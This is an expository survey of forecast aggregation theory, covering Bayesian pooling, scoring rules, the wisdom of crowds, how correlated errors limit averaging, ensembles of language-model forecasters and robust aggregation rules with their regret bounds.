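# Combining predictors that hold different information

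## What does it mean to pool information held by different predictors?

Forecast aggregation is the problem of combining several forecasts of one outcome into a single forecast. It arises whenever the relevant evidence is spread across several people, files or machines. Statisticians have studied it since the 1960s, and economists and computer scientists later joined them. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) starts with an example in which three weather services put the chance of rain in Tel Aviv on a Friday at 77%, 60% and 90%. All three had good reputations, and it was unclear what probability someone planning the weekend should use.

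Predictors that hold different information often can't give all their evidence to a single forecaster. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual obstacles. A doctor notices a patient's mood or smell but has no good way to put it into a model, while the model has learned from far more data than the doctor could use. The law or a contract may forbid the parties to share their records. One team may know how to train on CT scans and another on physicians' notes, but nobody can train on both. So the parties tend to exchange something much smaller, usually a probability, which omits much of their evidence.

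### The setting

Two predictors, Alice and Bob, forecast an outcome Y, which is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Each observes a different piece of evidence, called a *signal* (in machine learning, a *feature*). Before seeing their signals, they assign the same probability to Y = 1, called the *common prior*. Each then updates on their own signal using Bayes' rule and announces the resulting *posterior* probability as a forecast.

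Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, and a signal multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the signal is when Y = 1 than when Y = 0. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is positive ten times as often for sick people as for healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 1%. With five such tests, we can multiply the odds by ten for each positive result only if the tests' errors are independent. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on the next more likely, multiplying by ten each time overstates the odds of disease.

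The theory therefore represents the overlap with an *information structure*, the joint probability distribution of Y and everyone's signals. It gives the probability of each combination of outcome, Alice's signal and Bob's signal. Someone who knew the information structure and saw both signals could calculate the probability that Y = 1 given all the evidence. This probability is the *pooled forecast*, the benchmark for every method of combination. Arieli and colleagues picture it as the forecast of an omniscient expert. The standard is demanding because a real aggregator usually sees the reports and not the signals behind them, but it is the natural one for measuring how much information a method fails to use.

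### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is squared error. For a forecast f, the error is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not, so a forecast of 0.8 has an error of either 0.04 or 0.64.

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true belief. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. Neyman gives an example of a rule that isn't, which is paying a friend the probability she gave to whatever weather occurs. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Reporting this earns her 0.54 on average (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), while reporting sun with certainty earns her 0.7, so she does better by misreporting her belief.

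Squared error also has a convenient link to the pooled forecast. Fix everyone's signals, let p be the pooled forecast for that case, and let f be any other forecast made from the same evidence or from less. Since the event happens with probability p, the expected squared error of f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), is the expected squared error of the pooled forecast, the noise that remains after using all the evidence. Subtracting it leaves (f − p)². So, averaged over all cases, a forecast's squared error exceeds the pooled forecast's by the mean squared distance between the two.

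*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that, in prediction generally, we observe outcomes but not the underlying probability p. A large total error may come from a poor forecast or from outcomes that are hard to predict, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which. Comparing two methods on the same cases is safer, because the noise term is the same for both and cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

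*Calibration* is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days when they give rain a 60% chance, and likewise for every other probability they use. Someone who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Still, two calibrated forecasters can provide much more information than one. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which a run of days is divided into thirds. Expert 1 gives rain a chance of 1/3 in the first two thirds and 2/3 in the last. Expert 2 gives it a chance of 2/3 in the first third and 1/3 afterwards. Because Expert 1 is calibrated, the rain rate in the last third must be 2/3. Because Expert 2 is calibrated, the rain rate across the middle and last thirds together must be 1/3, and the last third already accounts for all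 of that rain. So it never rains in the middle third, although both experts gave rain a chance of 1/3 there.

The excess errors follow from the identity above, if each expert knows no more than the forecasts reveal:

| Forecast | First third | Middle third | Last third | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Average of the two experts | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.056 |
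| Expert 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.074 |
| Expert 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.074 |
| Long-run average every day | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0.099 |

The average beats both experts, but it is the only row that is not calibrated, because it rains on two-thirds of the days when the average is 1/2. The example is also unusually easy, since only one set of rain rates fits the calibrated records. In general many different sets fit, and Guo and colleagues spend most of their paper on what to do in that case.

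### Identical reports, different answers

The central difficulty arises even in a simple case. Alice and Bob share a prior of 1/2, and each has a test result that is right 80% of the time. Both results are positive, so each reports 0.8.

Suppose two predictors start from even odds and each reports a probability of 0.8. If they read the same test, there is only one piece of evidence, and the pooled forecast is 0.8. If they ran separate tests with unrelated errors, each result contributes odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, and the pooled forecast is 16/17, or about 0.94. The reports are identical in both cases, so someone who sees only the reports can't tell which pooled forecast is correct.

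Suppose two reports of accuracy p agree. The probability that they are correct is p if one is a copy of the other, and p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) if they are independent. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule that uses only the reports can give the right answer in both cases, even if it is also given p. In at least one case its error must be at least half the gap between the two answers, or about 0.07 when p = 0.8. Bara gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. They may have separately examined its accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers, or they may all have drawn on the same credit-rating report. Reading their arguments closely is only a limited help in telling which, because people can retell one source in very different words, and independent evidence can produce nearly identical reports.

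The prior matters as much as the overlap. If the two reports are still 0.8 and the tests are still independent, but the common prior is 0.9, then each test has lowered the forecast slightly, and combining the results should lower it further. The rule for independent signals is to multiply the reported odds and divide by the prior odds once, so as not to count the prior twice. This gives odds of 4 × 4 / 9, or about 1.8, which is a probability of 0.64. Averaging cannot produce a forecast below both reports, and neither can any rule that treats 0.8 as favorable evidence because it is above one half.

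In that example, a single extra fact about who saw what would fix the problem. The *parity example* is worse. Alice and Bob each see the result of their own fair coin flip, written as 0 or 1, and Y is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about Y, so Alice and Bob both report 1/2, even though they would know Y for certain if they shared their bits.

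*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a business example. One AI agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which connector arrived, and they need to determine whether the two match. If each connector is equally likely to be either type, both agents correctly put the chance of a match at 50%, whatever they have seen. Sharing those percentages therefore gives them no new information, but they can answer the question by telling each other the connector types.

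Even someone who knows the information structure in the parity set-up has no better forecast than 1/2 after receiving two reports of 1/2. That forecast has an expected squared error of 1/4, while a forecast based on the pooled information has an error of zero. Arieli and colleagues use this case to show that without some restriction on the information structure, no way of combining two forecasts is guaranteed to do better than ignoring both.

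### Substitutes and complements

These examples are at opposite ends of a scale. A signal's value is the amount by which it lowers the expected squared error of the best available forecast. Two signals are *substitutes* if each is worth less once the other is known, and *complements* if each is worth more. With more than two parties, signals are substitutes if a new signal helps someone who holds a set of signals no more than it helps someone who holds only part of that set.

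With a prior of 1/2, the starting error is 0.25. One test with 80% accuracy reduces it to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. Seeing the same test result again doesn't reduce the error further, so copies are the extreme case of substitutes. A second, independent test reduces the error to about 0.118. This gain of 0.042 is less than half the first gain, so these tests are also substitutes, even though they are independent. In the parity example, learning the first bit doesn't reduce the error, and learning the second reduces it by the full 0.25, so the bits are complements.

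Exact parity is presumably rare outside textbooks, but milder complements are not. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give two examples from weather. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Dew point and temperature tend to be complements, because rain is more likely when the two are close together, and either alone is only a weak guide.

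Whether signals are substitutes depends on the question as well as on the evidence. In another of Chen and Waggoner's examples, each party holds two bits. The first bit is the same for both parties and settles one question, while a second question depends only on the parity of their second bits. The parties' signals count as substitutes if the first question has a slightly higher payoff, and as complements if the second does. Chen and Waggoner also looked for non-trivial signals that would be substitutes in every decision problem, and their answer was broadly negative. This is a real limitation for much of the theory of agreement and of prediction markets, which assumes substitutes.

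### When one party sees everything the other sees

Two experts' evidence is nested when one of them observes the other's signal and possibly something more. Arieli and colleagues call such experts *Blackwell-ordered*. For example, a consultant might read a junior doctor's whole file and then examine the patient. The pooled forecast is then the better-informed expert's forecast, because the other expert's forecast adds no information.

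The aggregator still has to know which expert is better informed, and this can be hard to judge from the forecasts alone. In one case that Arieli and colleagues construct, the less-informed expert forecasts 0.2. The other expert has an extra signal, which moves the forecast to 0 with probability 5/7 and to 0.7 with probability 2/7. When the reports are 0.2 and 0.7, the right answer is 0.7, even though 0.2 is further from 0.5 and looks more confident.

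*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) uses a looser comparison that also carries Blackwell's name. It ranks one calibrated expert above another if the first expert's forecasts are a more spread-out version of the second's. For example, the first might forecast 0.1 and 0.5 on two equally common kinds of case where the second forecasts 0.3 on both. For someone who can consult only one of them, the higher-ranked expert is at least as useful for any decision. But the other may still have something to add, unless the higher-ranked expert has seen everything the other has. Suppose one test is right 90% of the time, an independent test is right 80% of the time, and the prior is 1/2. The first test ranks higher, but if it is positive, the second still moves the forecast from 0.9 to about 0.97 when it agrees and to about 0.69 when it does not.

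### Four things that separate the methods

Methods of pooling differ mostly in what they take for granted, and the two small examples show what each assumption buys.

A record of past outcomes can help show whether predictors share evidence. If Alice and Bob have both reported 0.8 on a thousand earlier cases of the same kind, one can count how often the event happened. A figure near 80% points to shared evidence, and a figure near 94% points to independent evidence. A record of reports doesn't help with the parity problem, because both predictors report 0.5 every time. The record would have to contain the bits themselves. Often there is no record at all. Arieli and colleagues consider a patient who receives two prognoses and faces the problem only once.

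Methods also differ in how many rounds of communication they allow. Some take only one number from each party. Others, like that of Collina and colleagues, let the parties hear each other's forecasts and revise their own, which can reveal evidence that the first forecasts did not. With parity, exchanging forecasts reveals nothing, because neither party ever has a reason to move from 1/2, so what the parties are allowed to send matters more than how often they send it.

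Pooling also depends on what the aggregator knows about the information structure. Tang and Zhang observe that if the aggregator knows the full joint distribution, combining forecasts is in principle ordinary Bayesian inference. Otherwise, it can look for a rule that performs tolerably in the worst case over some class of structures. Knowing the joint distribution fully resolves the case of the two 0.8s, but it doesn't help with parity when the aggregator receives only the reports.

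Everything so far has also assumed that predictors report honestly. If Bob gains from a high number, we may learn very little from his 0.8. A proper scoring rule gives him a reason to report truthfully if the outcome eventually becomes known and the score is what he cares about. But a predictor can give an honest forecast and still misrepresent where it came from. Bara notes that participants who benefit from looking independent have a motive to hide a shared source. If two participants who both report 0.8 do this, anyone who combines their reports as independent will get an unwarranted 0.94 instead of the correct 0.8.

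## When does averaging many predictions work?

Averaging is the simplest way to combine forecasts. It needs no record of past outcomes and no knowledge of who saw what.

The most famous success of averaging came at a livestock show in the west of England, where people paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and, in *Vox Populi* (1907), reported 787 guesses with a median of 1,207 pounds, against a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208, 11 pounds above the true weight of 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197, a number that only one of the 787 competitors had picked.

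The individual guesses were much less accurate. About half were below 1,162 pounds or above 1,236, and the standard deviation was about 62 pounds. Since the mean was right, the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single guess was also about 62 pounds.

### Why errors cancel

A little algebra explains how a crowd can be right while its members are wrong. Let x₁, …, xₙ be predictions of a quantity y, and let x̄ be their average. Each error splits into two parts:

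xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y).

Now square both sides and average over the n predictors. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and the rest rearranges to

(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the predictions. In Galton's data, the average squared error and the spread are both about 3,831, so the squared error of the average is about zero. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 paper on neural networks.

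The spread is never negative, so the average does at least as well as a randomly chosen member would be expected to, though it may do worse than the best member. The identity doesn't imply that adding people who disagree will help, because they can raise the members' average squared error by more than they raise the spread. Suppose an event happens and two forecasters had both given it 0.6, so the squared error of their average is 0.16. Replacing one of them with someone who said 0.2 raises the spread from 0 to 0.04, but it also raises the members' average squared error from 0.16 to 0.40, so the squared error of their average rises to 0.36. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) repeats this warning from critics of the diversity literature and cites forecasting data in which a wider spread went with a larger collective error.

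The classic result for yes-or-no votes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the majority decides. If p is above 1/2, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, the majority of three voters is right with probability 0.648, which is the sum of the probabilities that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) and that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The probability rises to about 0.75 with 11 voters and about 0.98 with 101. If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best jury is a single person.

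The gain from majority voting depends mostly on jurors making independent errors. If each of 101 jurors is right 60% of the time, but 100 of them copy the other one, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Weaker dependence limits the majority's accuracy too. If a tenth of cases contain a misleading detail that fools nearly everyone, no jury, however large, will be right much more than 90% of the time.

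### How correlation limits the gain

For averages, we can work out the cost of dependence exactly. Suppose the errors of n forecasters average out to zero over many questions, and each has variance s². Suppose also that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

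As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so the variance never drops below rs². Averaging n correlated forecasters reduces the variance as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, and that number never exceeds 1/r.

The table gives the variance of the average as a share of one forecaster's variance. The correlations of 0.2 and 0.77 are roughly those found in one study for human forecasters and language models, respectively. The last section discusses them further.

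| Number of forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Small correlations between errors matter a great deal in large crowds. If Galton's competitors had erred independently and without bias, the typical error of their mean would have been 62/√787, or about 2 pounds. A correlation of 0.1 would have raised it to about 20 pounds. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a study of infectious disease forecasting, finds that an ensemble of 28 hypothetical, equally skilled models would be near-perfect if their errors were independent, but would quickly lose its advantage as the correlation rose. A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it and it adds its full square to the squared error.

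So far the forecasters have been equally good. When they aren't, a plain average can be worse than its best member, and correlation decides how soon this happens. Take two unbiased forecasters whose errors have standard deviations s and ks, where k is at least 1. The variance of their average error is s²(1 + k² + 2rk)/4, which is smaller than s² only if

k² + 2rk < 3.

With independent errors, giving the weaker forecaster equal weight helps as long as their typical error is less than 73% larger than the stronger one's. This limit falls to 54% at r = 0.2, 13% at r = 0.77 and zero at r = 1. An aggregator who knows s, k and r can do better with unequal weights, but estimating these values requires a record of past outcomes.

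### Averaging probabilities

Probabilities have two natural averages. The *linear pool* is the ordinary mean. The *logarithmic pool* takes the mean of the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99, the linear pool gives about 0.75 and the logarithmic pool about 0.91. The logarithmic pool gives more influence to confident forecasts, which is good if the confidence is justified, but a single forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can determine the result by itself.

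Linear pools have a systematic flaw. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) studied it, and Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, summarize their finding: a linear pool may need recalibrating even when every forecast in it is calibrated. The case of two forecasters shows why. Let f₁ and f₂ be calibrated forecasts of an outcome Y, and let m be their average. Because f₁ is calibrated, its covariance with Y equals its own variance, and likewise for f₂. It follows that

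Cov(m, Y) = (Var f₁ + Var f₂)/2,

Var(m) = (Var f₁ + Var f₂ + 2 Cov(f₁, f₂))/4.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Var(f₁ − f₂)/4, which is positive if the two ever differ by varying amounts. (Two calibrated forecasters can't differ by a constant, since both must match the long-run event rate.) The best-fitting line for Y against m therefore has a slope of

1 + Var(f₁ − f₂) / (4 Var(m)).

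The average is underconfident because its slope is greater than 1, the slope of a calibrated forecast. When the average rises by one percentage point, the event rate tends to rise by more than one. In the earlier example of the two rain forecasters, which is an extreme case, it rained on two-thirds of the days when their average was 1/2 and never when it was 1/3.

The usual fix is *extremizing*, which pushes the average away from 0.5. A common version raises the odds to a power a greater than 1. For example, an average of 0.7 has odds of 2.33. With a = 2, the odds become 5.44, which is a probability of 0.84. For two independent tests and a prior of 1/2, squaring the odds of the logarithmic pool gives exactly the pooled forecast, so two reports of 0.8 become 0.94.

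The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. The partial-information model of Satopää and colleagues (2016) treats the evidence as many small, independent pieces, and the event happens if their sum is positive. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see a quarter of the evidence and both arrive at 0.72. Their average is 0.72 however much evidence they share, but the best combined forecast is 0.72 if they saw the same quarter, 0.79 if half of what each saw was common to both, and 0.92 if they saw separate quarters.

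Extremizing has worked well with human forecasters. Satopää and colleagues (2014) fitted a single extremizing parameter to data from a forecasting tournament in which more than 1,300 people predicted 69 geopolitical events, and their method beat several standard ways of averaging. Partly separate evidence may not be the only reason. Peng and colleagues note that Baron and colleagues (2014) identified a second, which is that the limits of the probability scale push noisy forecasts towards the middle. Someone whose honest view is 0.97 can err upwards by at most 0.03 but downwards by much more, so noise pulls the average of many such people below 0.97.

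The correction does harm when the forecasters share their evidence. If everyone who says 0.8 has read the same report, pushing the average to 0.94 adds about 0.02 to the expected squared error. It also does harm when it pushes the average away from the wrong point, as extremizing away from one half does in the earlier example, where two forecasters say 0.8 and the prior is 0.9.

The derivation above also assumed calibrated forecasters. If forecasters are overconfident, their average should be moved towards 50% instead of extremized. Douven asked 15 language models, without web access, for probabilities on questions from the prediction platform Manifold. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the plain mean of the ten cloud-hosted models had a squared error of 0.312, while the logarithmic pool of the same ten, which leans further towards confident forecasts,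 had 0.360. Both did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25, and extremizing would not have fixed this. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, take a plain mean of several models' forecasts in their own pipeline and then cap it at 5% and 95%.

### When forecasters hear each other

Forecasters can also become dependent by listening to each other. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let people revise their estimates of factual quantities after seeing other people's estimates. The estimates moved closer together, but the collective estimate got no more accurate. The error identity implies that if the spread shrinks and the average stays the same, the average squared error must fall by as much as the spread did. Individual estimates therefore improve on average, even though the collective estimate doesn't. A tight cluster of estimates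 can then look like strong independent agreement when it may only be the result of imitation.

Becker and colleagues (2017) found that in networks where everyone had about equal influence, the group average became more accurate as people revised their estimates, because those with worse estimates tended to move more. In networks with one central person, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

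Averaging reduces error less when one person has much more influence than the others. Suppose 100 people start with independent, equally good estimates, and after discussion everyone settles on a weighted average in which one person has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally. The variance of this consensus is 0.5² + 99 × (0.5/99)² ≈ 0.25 times that of one estimate, about the same as for a plain average of four people's estimates.

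An AI system that many people consult could become such a figure. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the DeGroot model, a standard model of social learning in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. Each person starts with one independent, unbiased signal about an unknown number, and the benchmark is the simple average of those signals. The paper adds an AI aggregator, which in every period blends a weighted average of people's current beliefs with its own previous output. People put some weight on the new output when they update, so the aggregator soon trains on beliefs it helped form.

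The main result is that a range of training weights (how much each group's beliefs count in the aggregator's data) brings the final consensus closer to the benchmark across many possible networks and patterns of AI use if the aggregator updates slowly, but no such range exists if it updates too quickly. When a population has a large group and a small one, and people mostly talk within their own group, the large group's beliefs already count for too much. A fast aggregator feeds this distortion back before other information can correct it. Using separate aggregators for separate topics or communities improves learning in every environment the model allows, while replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

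These theorems assume that people update mechanically and never ask whether they have heard a piece of information before, but real people sometimes do ask. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for the effect among forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts did shift towards what language models would say, but Spiro could explain the shift by the forecasts and the models' answers both moving towards the truth. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and experienced forecasters are probably the people least inclined to copy a chatbot.

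### Crowds of language models

Much of the recent work on averaging uses language models as the crowd. In an influential early study of this "silicon crowd", Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) compared the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions with the forecasts of 925 people in a tournament and found no statistically significant difference. Thirty-one questions are too few to reveal a modest difference, and Douven points out that the people were non-expert volunteers who answered once and did not interact. The mean forecast of Douven's 15 models did much worse than a prediction market, where traders respond to each other. The models' mean had a squared error of 0.266, compared with 0.132 for the market price on the date the newest models' training data ended.

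Systems that search for current evidence have since come much closer to the accuracy of expert humans. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasting. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, gathers forecasts from an ensemble of models, and uses another model to review their reasoning and produce the final number. It is hard to tell how much of its accuracy comes from combining forecasts rather than from searching.

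The human side of that comparison dates from 2024, and the institute extrapolates statistically to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a fixed baseline is no substitute for people forecasting the same questions live. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Metaculus does run a live contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

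Averaging several models should produce better forecasts than using one, but the gain depends on how correlated their errors are. Spiro measured this correlation for three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The mean was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, three models at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.3. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging does not remove this shared bias.

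The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error includes the same randomness from the outcome. Two forecasters who knew the exact chance of rain would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even though neither had made a mistake. On questions whose answers the models were unlikely to have seen in training, the models' mean squared error was 0.234 and the Metaculus community's was 0.100. If the community's forecasts were close to the best possible, randomness alone could account for about two-fifths of the models' squared error and could produce a correlation of around 0.4 between models that share no mistakes.

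Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the right answer is fixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for company and size, which suggests that models' errors may become more correlated as models improve.

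A benchmark of Colombian law shows what this does to a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen independent voters who were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but those that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote can't find a correct minority. (The "surprisingly popular" method, which also asks voters to predict each other's answers, tries to.)

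It therefore helps to choose models partly for how much their errors differ. Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the team on the same questions, so the ranking is more believable than the exact gains.

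Peng and colleagues asked whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They divided 70 model configurations into 16 overlapping comparison groups and learned each pair's weights from earlier questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models equalled or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so one pair could have done this by chance, and someone who has to choose a pair in advance should expect worse results.

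Adding forecasters indiscriminately can undo the gain from averaging. In a test on predicting the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that every ensemble tested, whether of models, people or both, did worse than the best single model. Averaging the best human with the best model also did worse than that model alone. In the Metaculus contest, the ten best bots together trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08.

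## How well can forecasts be combined without knowing who knows what?

An outsider often has only two forecasts, without knowing the prior, how the evidence overlaps, or how well the forecasters did in the past. No rule can match the pooled forecast every time, because identical reports can require different answers. But some rules fail much less badly than others, and Arieli and colleagues proposed a way to measure how badly a rule fails.

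Let f be a rule that turns the reports x₁ and x₂ into a single forecast, and let p be the pooled forecast. The rule's loss under a given information structure is its excess squared error, the average of (f(x₁, x₂) − p)². Its *regret* over a class of information structures is its loss under the worst structure in the class, as if the outsider picked a rule and an adversary who knew the rule then picked the structure. Regret is easier to interpret as a square root. A regret of 0.04 means that the rule's root-mean-square distance from the pooled forecast is at most 20 percentage points under every structure in the class.

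If the adversary can pick any structure, the lowest possible regret is 1/4. Always answering 1/2 achieves this, since 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from p. No rule does better, because in the parity example both experts always report 1/2 while the pooled forecast is 0 or 1.

The reports in the parity example contain no information, which arguably makes this benchmark unfair. Arieli and colleagues show that the figure stays at 1/4 even if the benchmark is someone who knows the structure but sees only the reports. They alter the parity example so that each report falls just above or just below 1/2. In one version the event happens exactly when the reports match, and in another exactly when they differ. Anyone who knows which version applies can forecast perfectly, while the outsider still can't do much better than forecasting 1/2.

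### One expert knows more

Suppose the adversary must pick a structure in which one expert has seen everything the other has, but the outsider doesn't know which expert that is. The pooled forecast is then the better-informed expert's forecast, and a plain average differs from it by half the gap between the two reports. In the worst case, the prior is 1/2, one expert knows nothing beyond it, and the other knows the outcome. The reports are 1/2 and either 0 or 1, so the average is 1/4 or 3/4. It is always off by 1/4, which gives a regret of 1/16, or 0.0625.

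Here the outsider should have followed the expert who was certain, but always following the more extreme forecast is worse in general. In the earlier example where the less-informed expert says 0.2 and the better-informed one says 0.7, this rule gives 0.2, which is off by 0.5. With a prior of 1/2 and a mirror-image case (0.8 and 0.3), such pairs occur 2/7 of the time, so the regret is at least 2/7 × 0.25, or about 0.0714.

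The best rule gives more weight to the more confident forecast. The *precision* of a forecast x is 1/(x(1 − x)), which is 4 at x = 0.5, about 11 at x = 0.9, and grows without limit near 0 and 1. If the forecasts are at most 0.4 apart, the rule takes their average weighted by precision. If they are further apart, it weights them by the square root of precision. It adopts any forecast of exactly 0 or 1. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, the weights are 3/11 and 8/11 and the result is 0.82, compared with a plain average of 0.75. For 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 0.43, close to the plain average of 0.45.

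This rule has a regret of (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225, so its typical distance from the pooled forecast is at most 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for averaging.

No rule can do better, and the proof is short. Let the prior be 1/2, and let the less-informed expert report either x or 1 − x, where x is below 1/2. The other expert's extra signal either settles the outcome or moves the forecast to the opposite value, from x to 1 − x or the reverse. A coin flip decides which expert is the better-informed one. When the outsider sees the pair x and 1 − x, either could be the right answer, so the best reply is 1/2, which misses by 1/2 − x. The pair comes up with probability x/(1 − x), so the loss is at least

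x/(1 − x) × (1/2 − x)².

This is largest when x is about 0.19, where it equals 0.0225.

### Two experts with independent evidence

Now suppose the two signals are independent once we know whether the event happens. The earlier rule for independent signals (multiply the reported odds and divide by the prior odds) then gives the pooled forecast, so the outsider lacks only the prior. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prior chance of rain is 30% and each forecaster says either 10% or 50%. If both say 50%, each has found a separate reason to raise the estimate, so the pooled forecast is 70%, whereas the average is 50%.

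Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two reports as a guess at the prior. For reports of 0.6 and 0.9, the guess is 0.75, the odds are 1.5 × 9 / 3 = 4.5, and the combined forecast is 0.82. The precision rule gave the same answer because guessing the prior this way is algebraically identical to weighting by precision. The regret is 0.0260. One weakness is that when the experts agree, the rule returns their shared forecast, so it also gives 50% in the rain example.

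No rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225 here either. Suppose both experts report 1/2. If the prior was 0.19, both have raised it and the pooled forecast should be 0.81. If the prior was 0.81, both have lowered it and the pooled forecast should be 0.19. Guo, Hartline and colleagues found a rule that nearly reaches this bound, with a regret of 0.0226. They had a computer play the game repeatedly, with the adversary shifting towards the structures on which the current rule did worst. Their rule gives more extreme forecasts than the earlier rules when both experts say 0.1 or both say 0.9.

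These results assume that the experts' signals bear directly on the outcome. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, point out that a weather service observes conditions such as pressure and humidity, which affect the chance of rain but don't determine whether it rains. In their model, a hidden condition takes one of two values, each with its own chance of rain, and the outsider knows neither chance. Suppose the chances are 0.2 and 0.8. An expert who reports 0.8 is sure of the condition, so the chance of rain after two such reports is still 0.8, whereas the usual rule with a prior of 1/2 would give 0.94.

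This extra ignorance raises the lowest possible regret to at least 0.0234, and the regret of the average-as-prior rule to 0.0311. Chen and colleagues achieve a regret of 0.0255 by adding the two log odds and multiplying the sum by 0.585. Multiplying by 0.5 would give the logarithmic pool, so their rule extremizes mildly, turning two reports of 0.8 into about 0.84.

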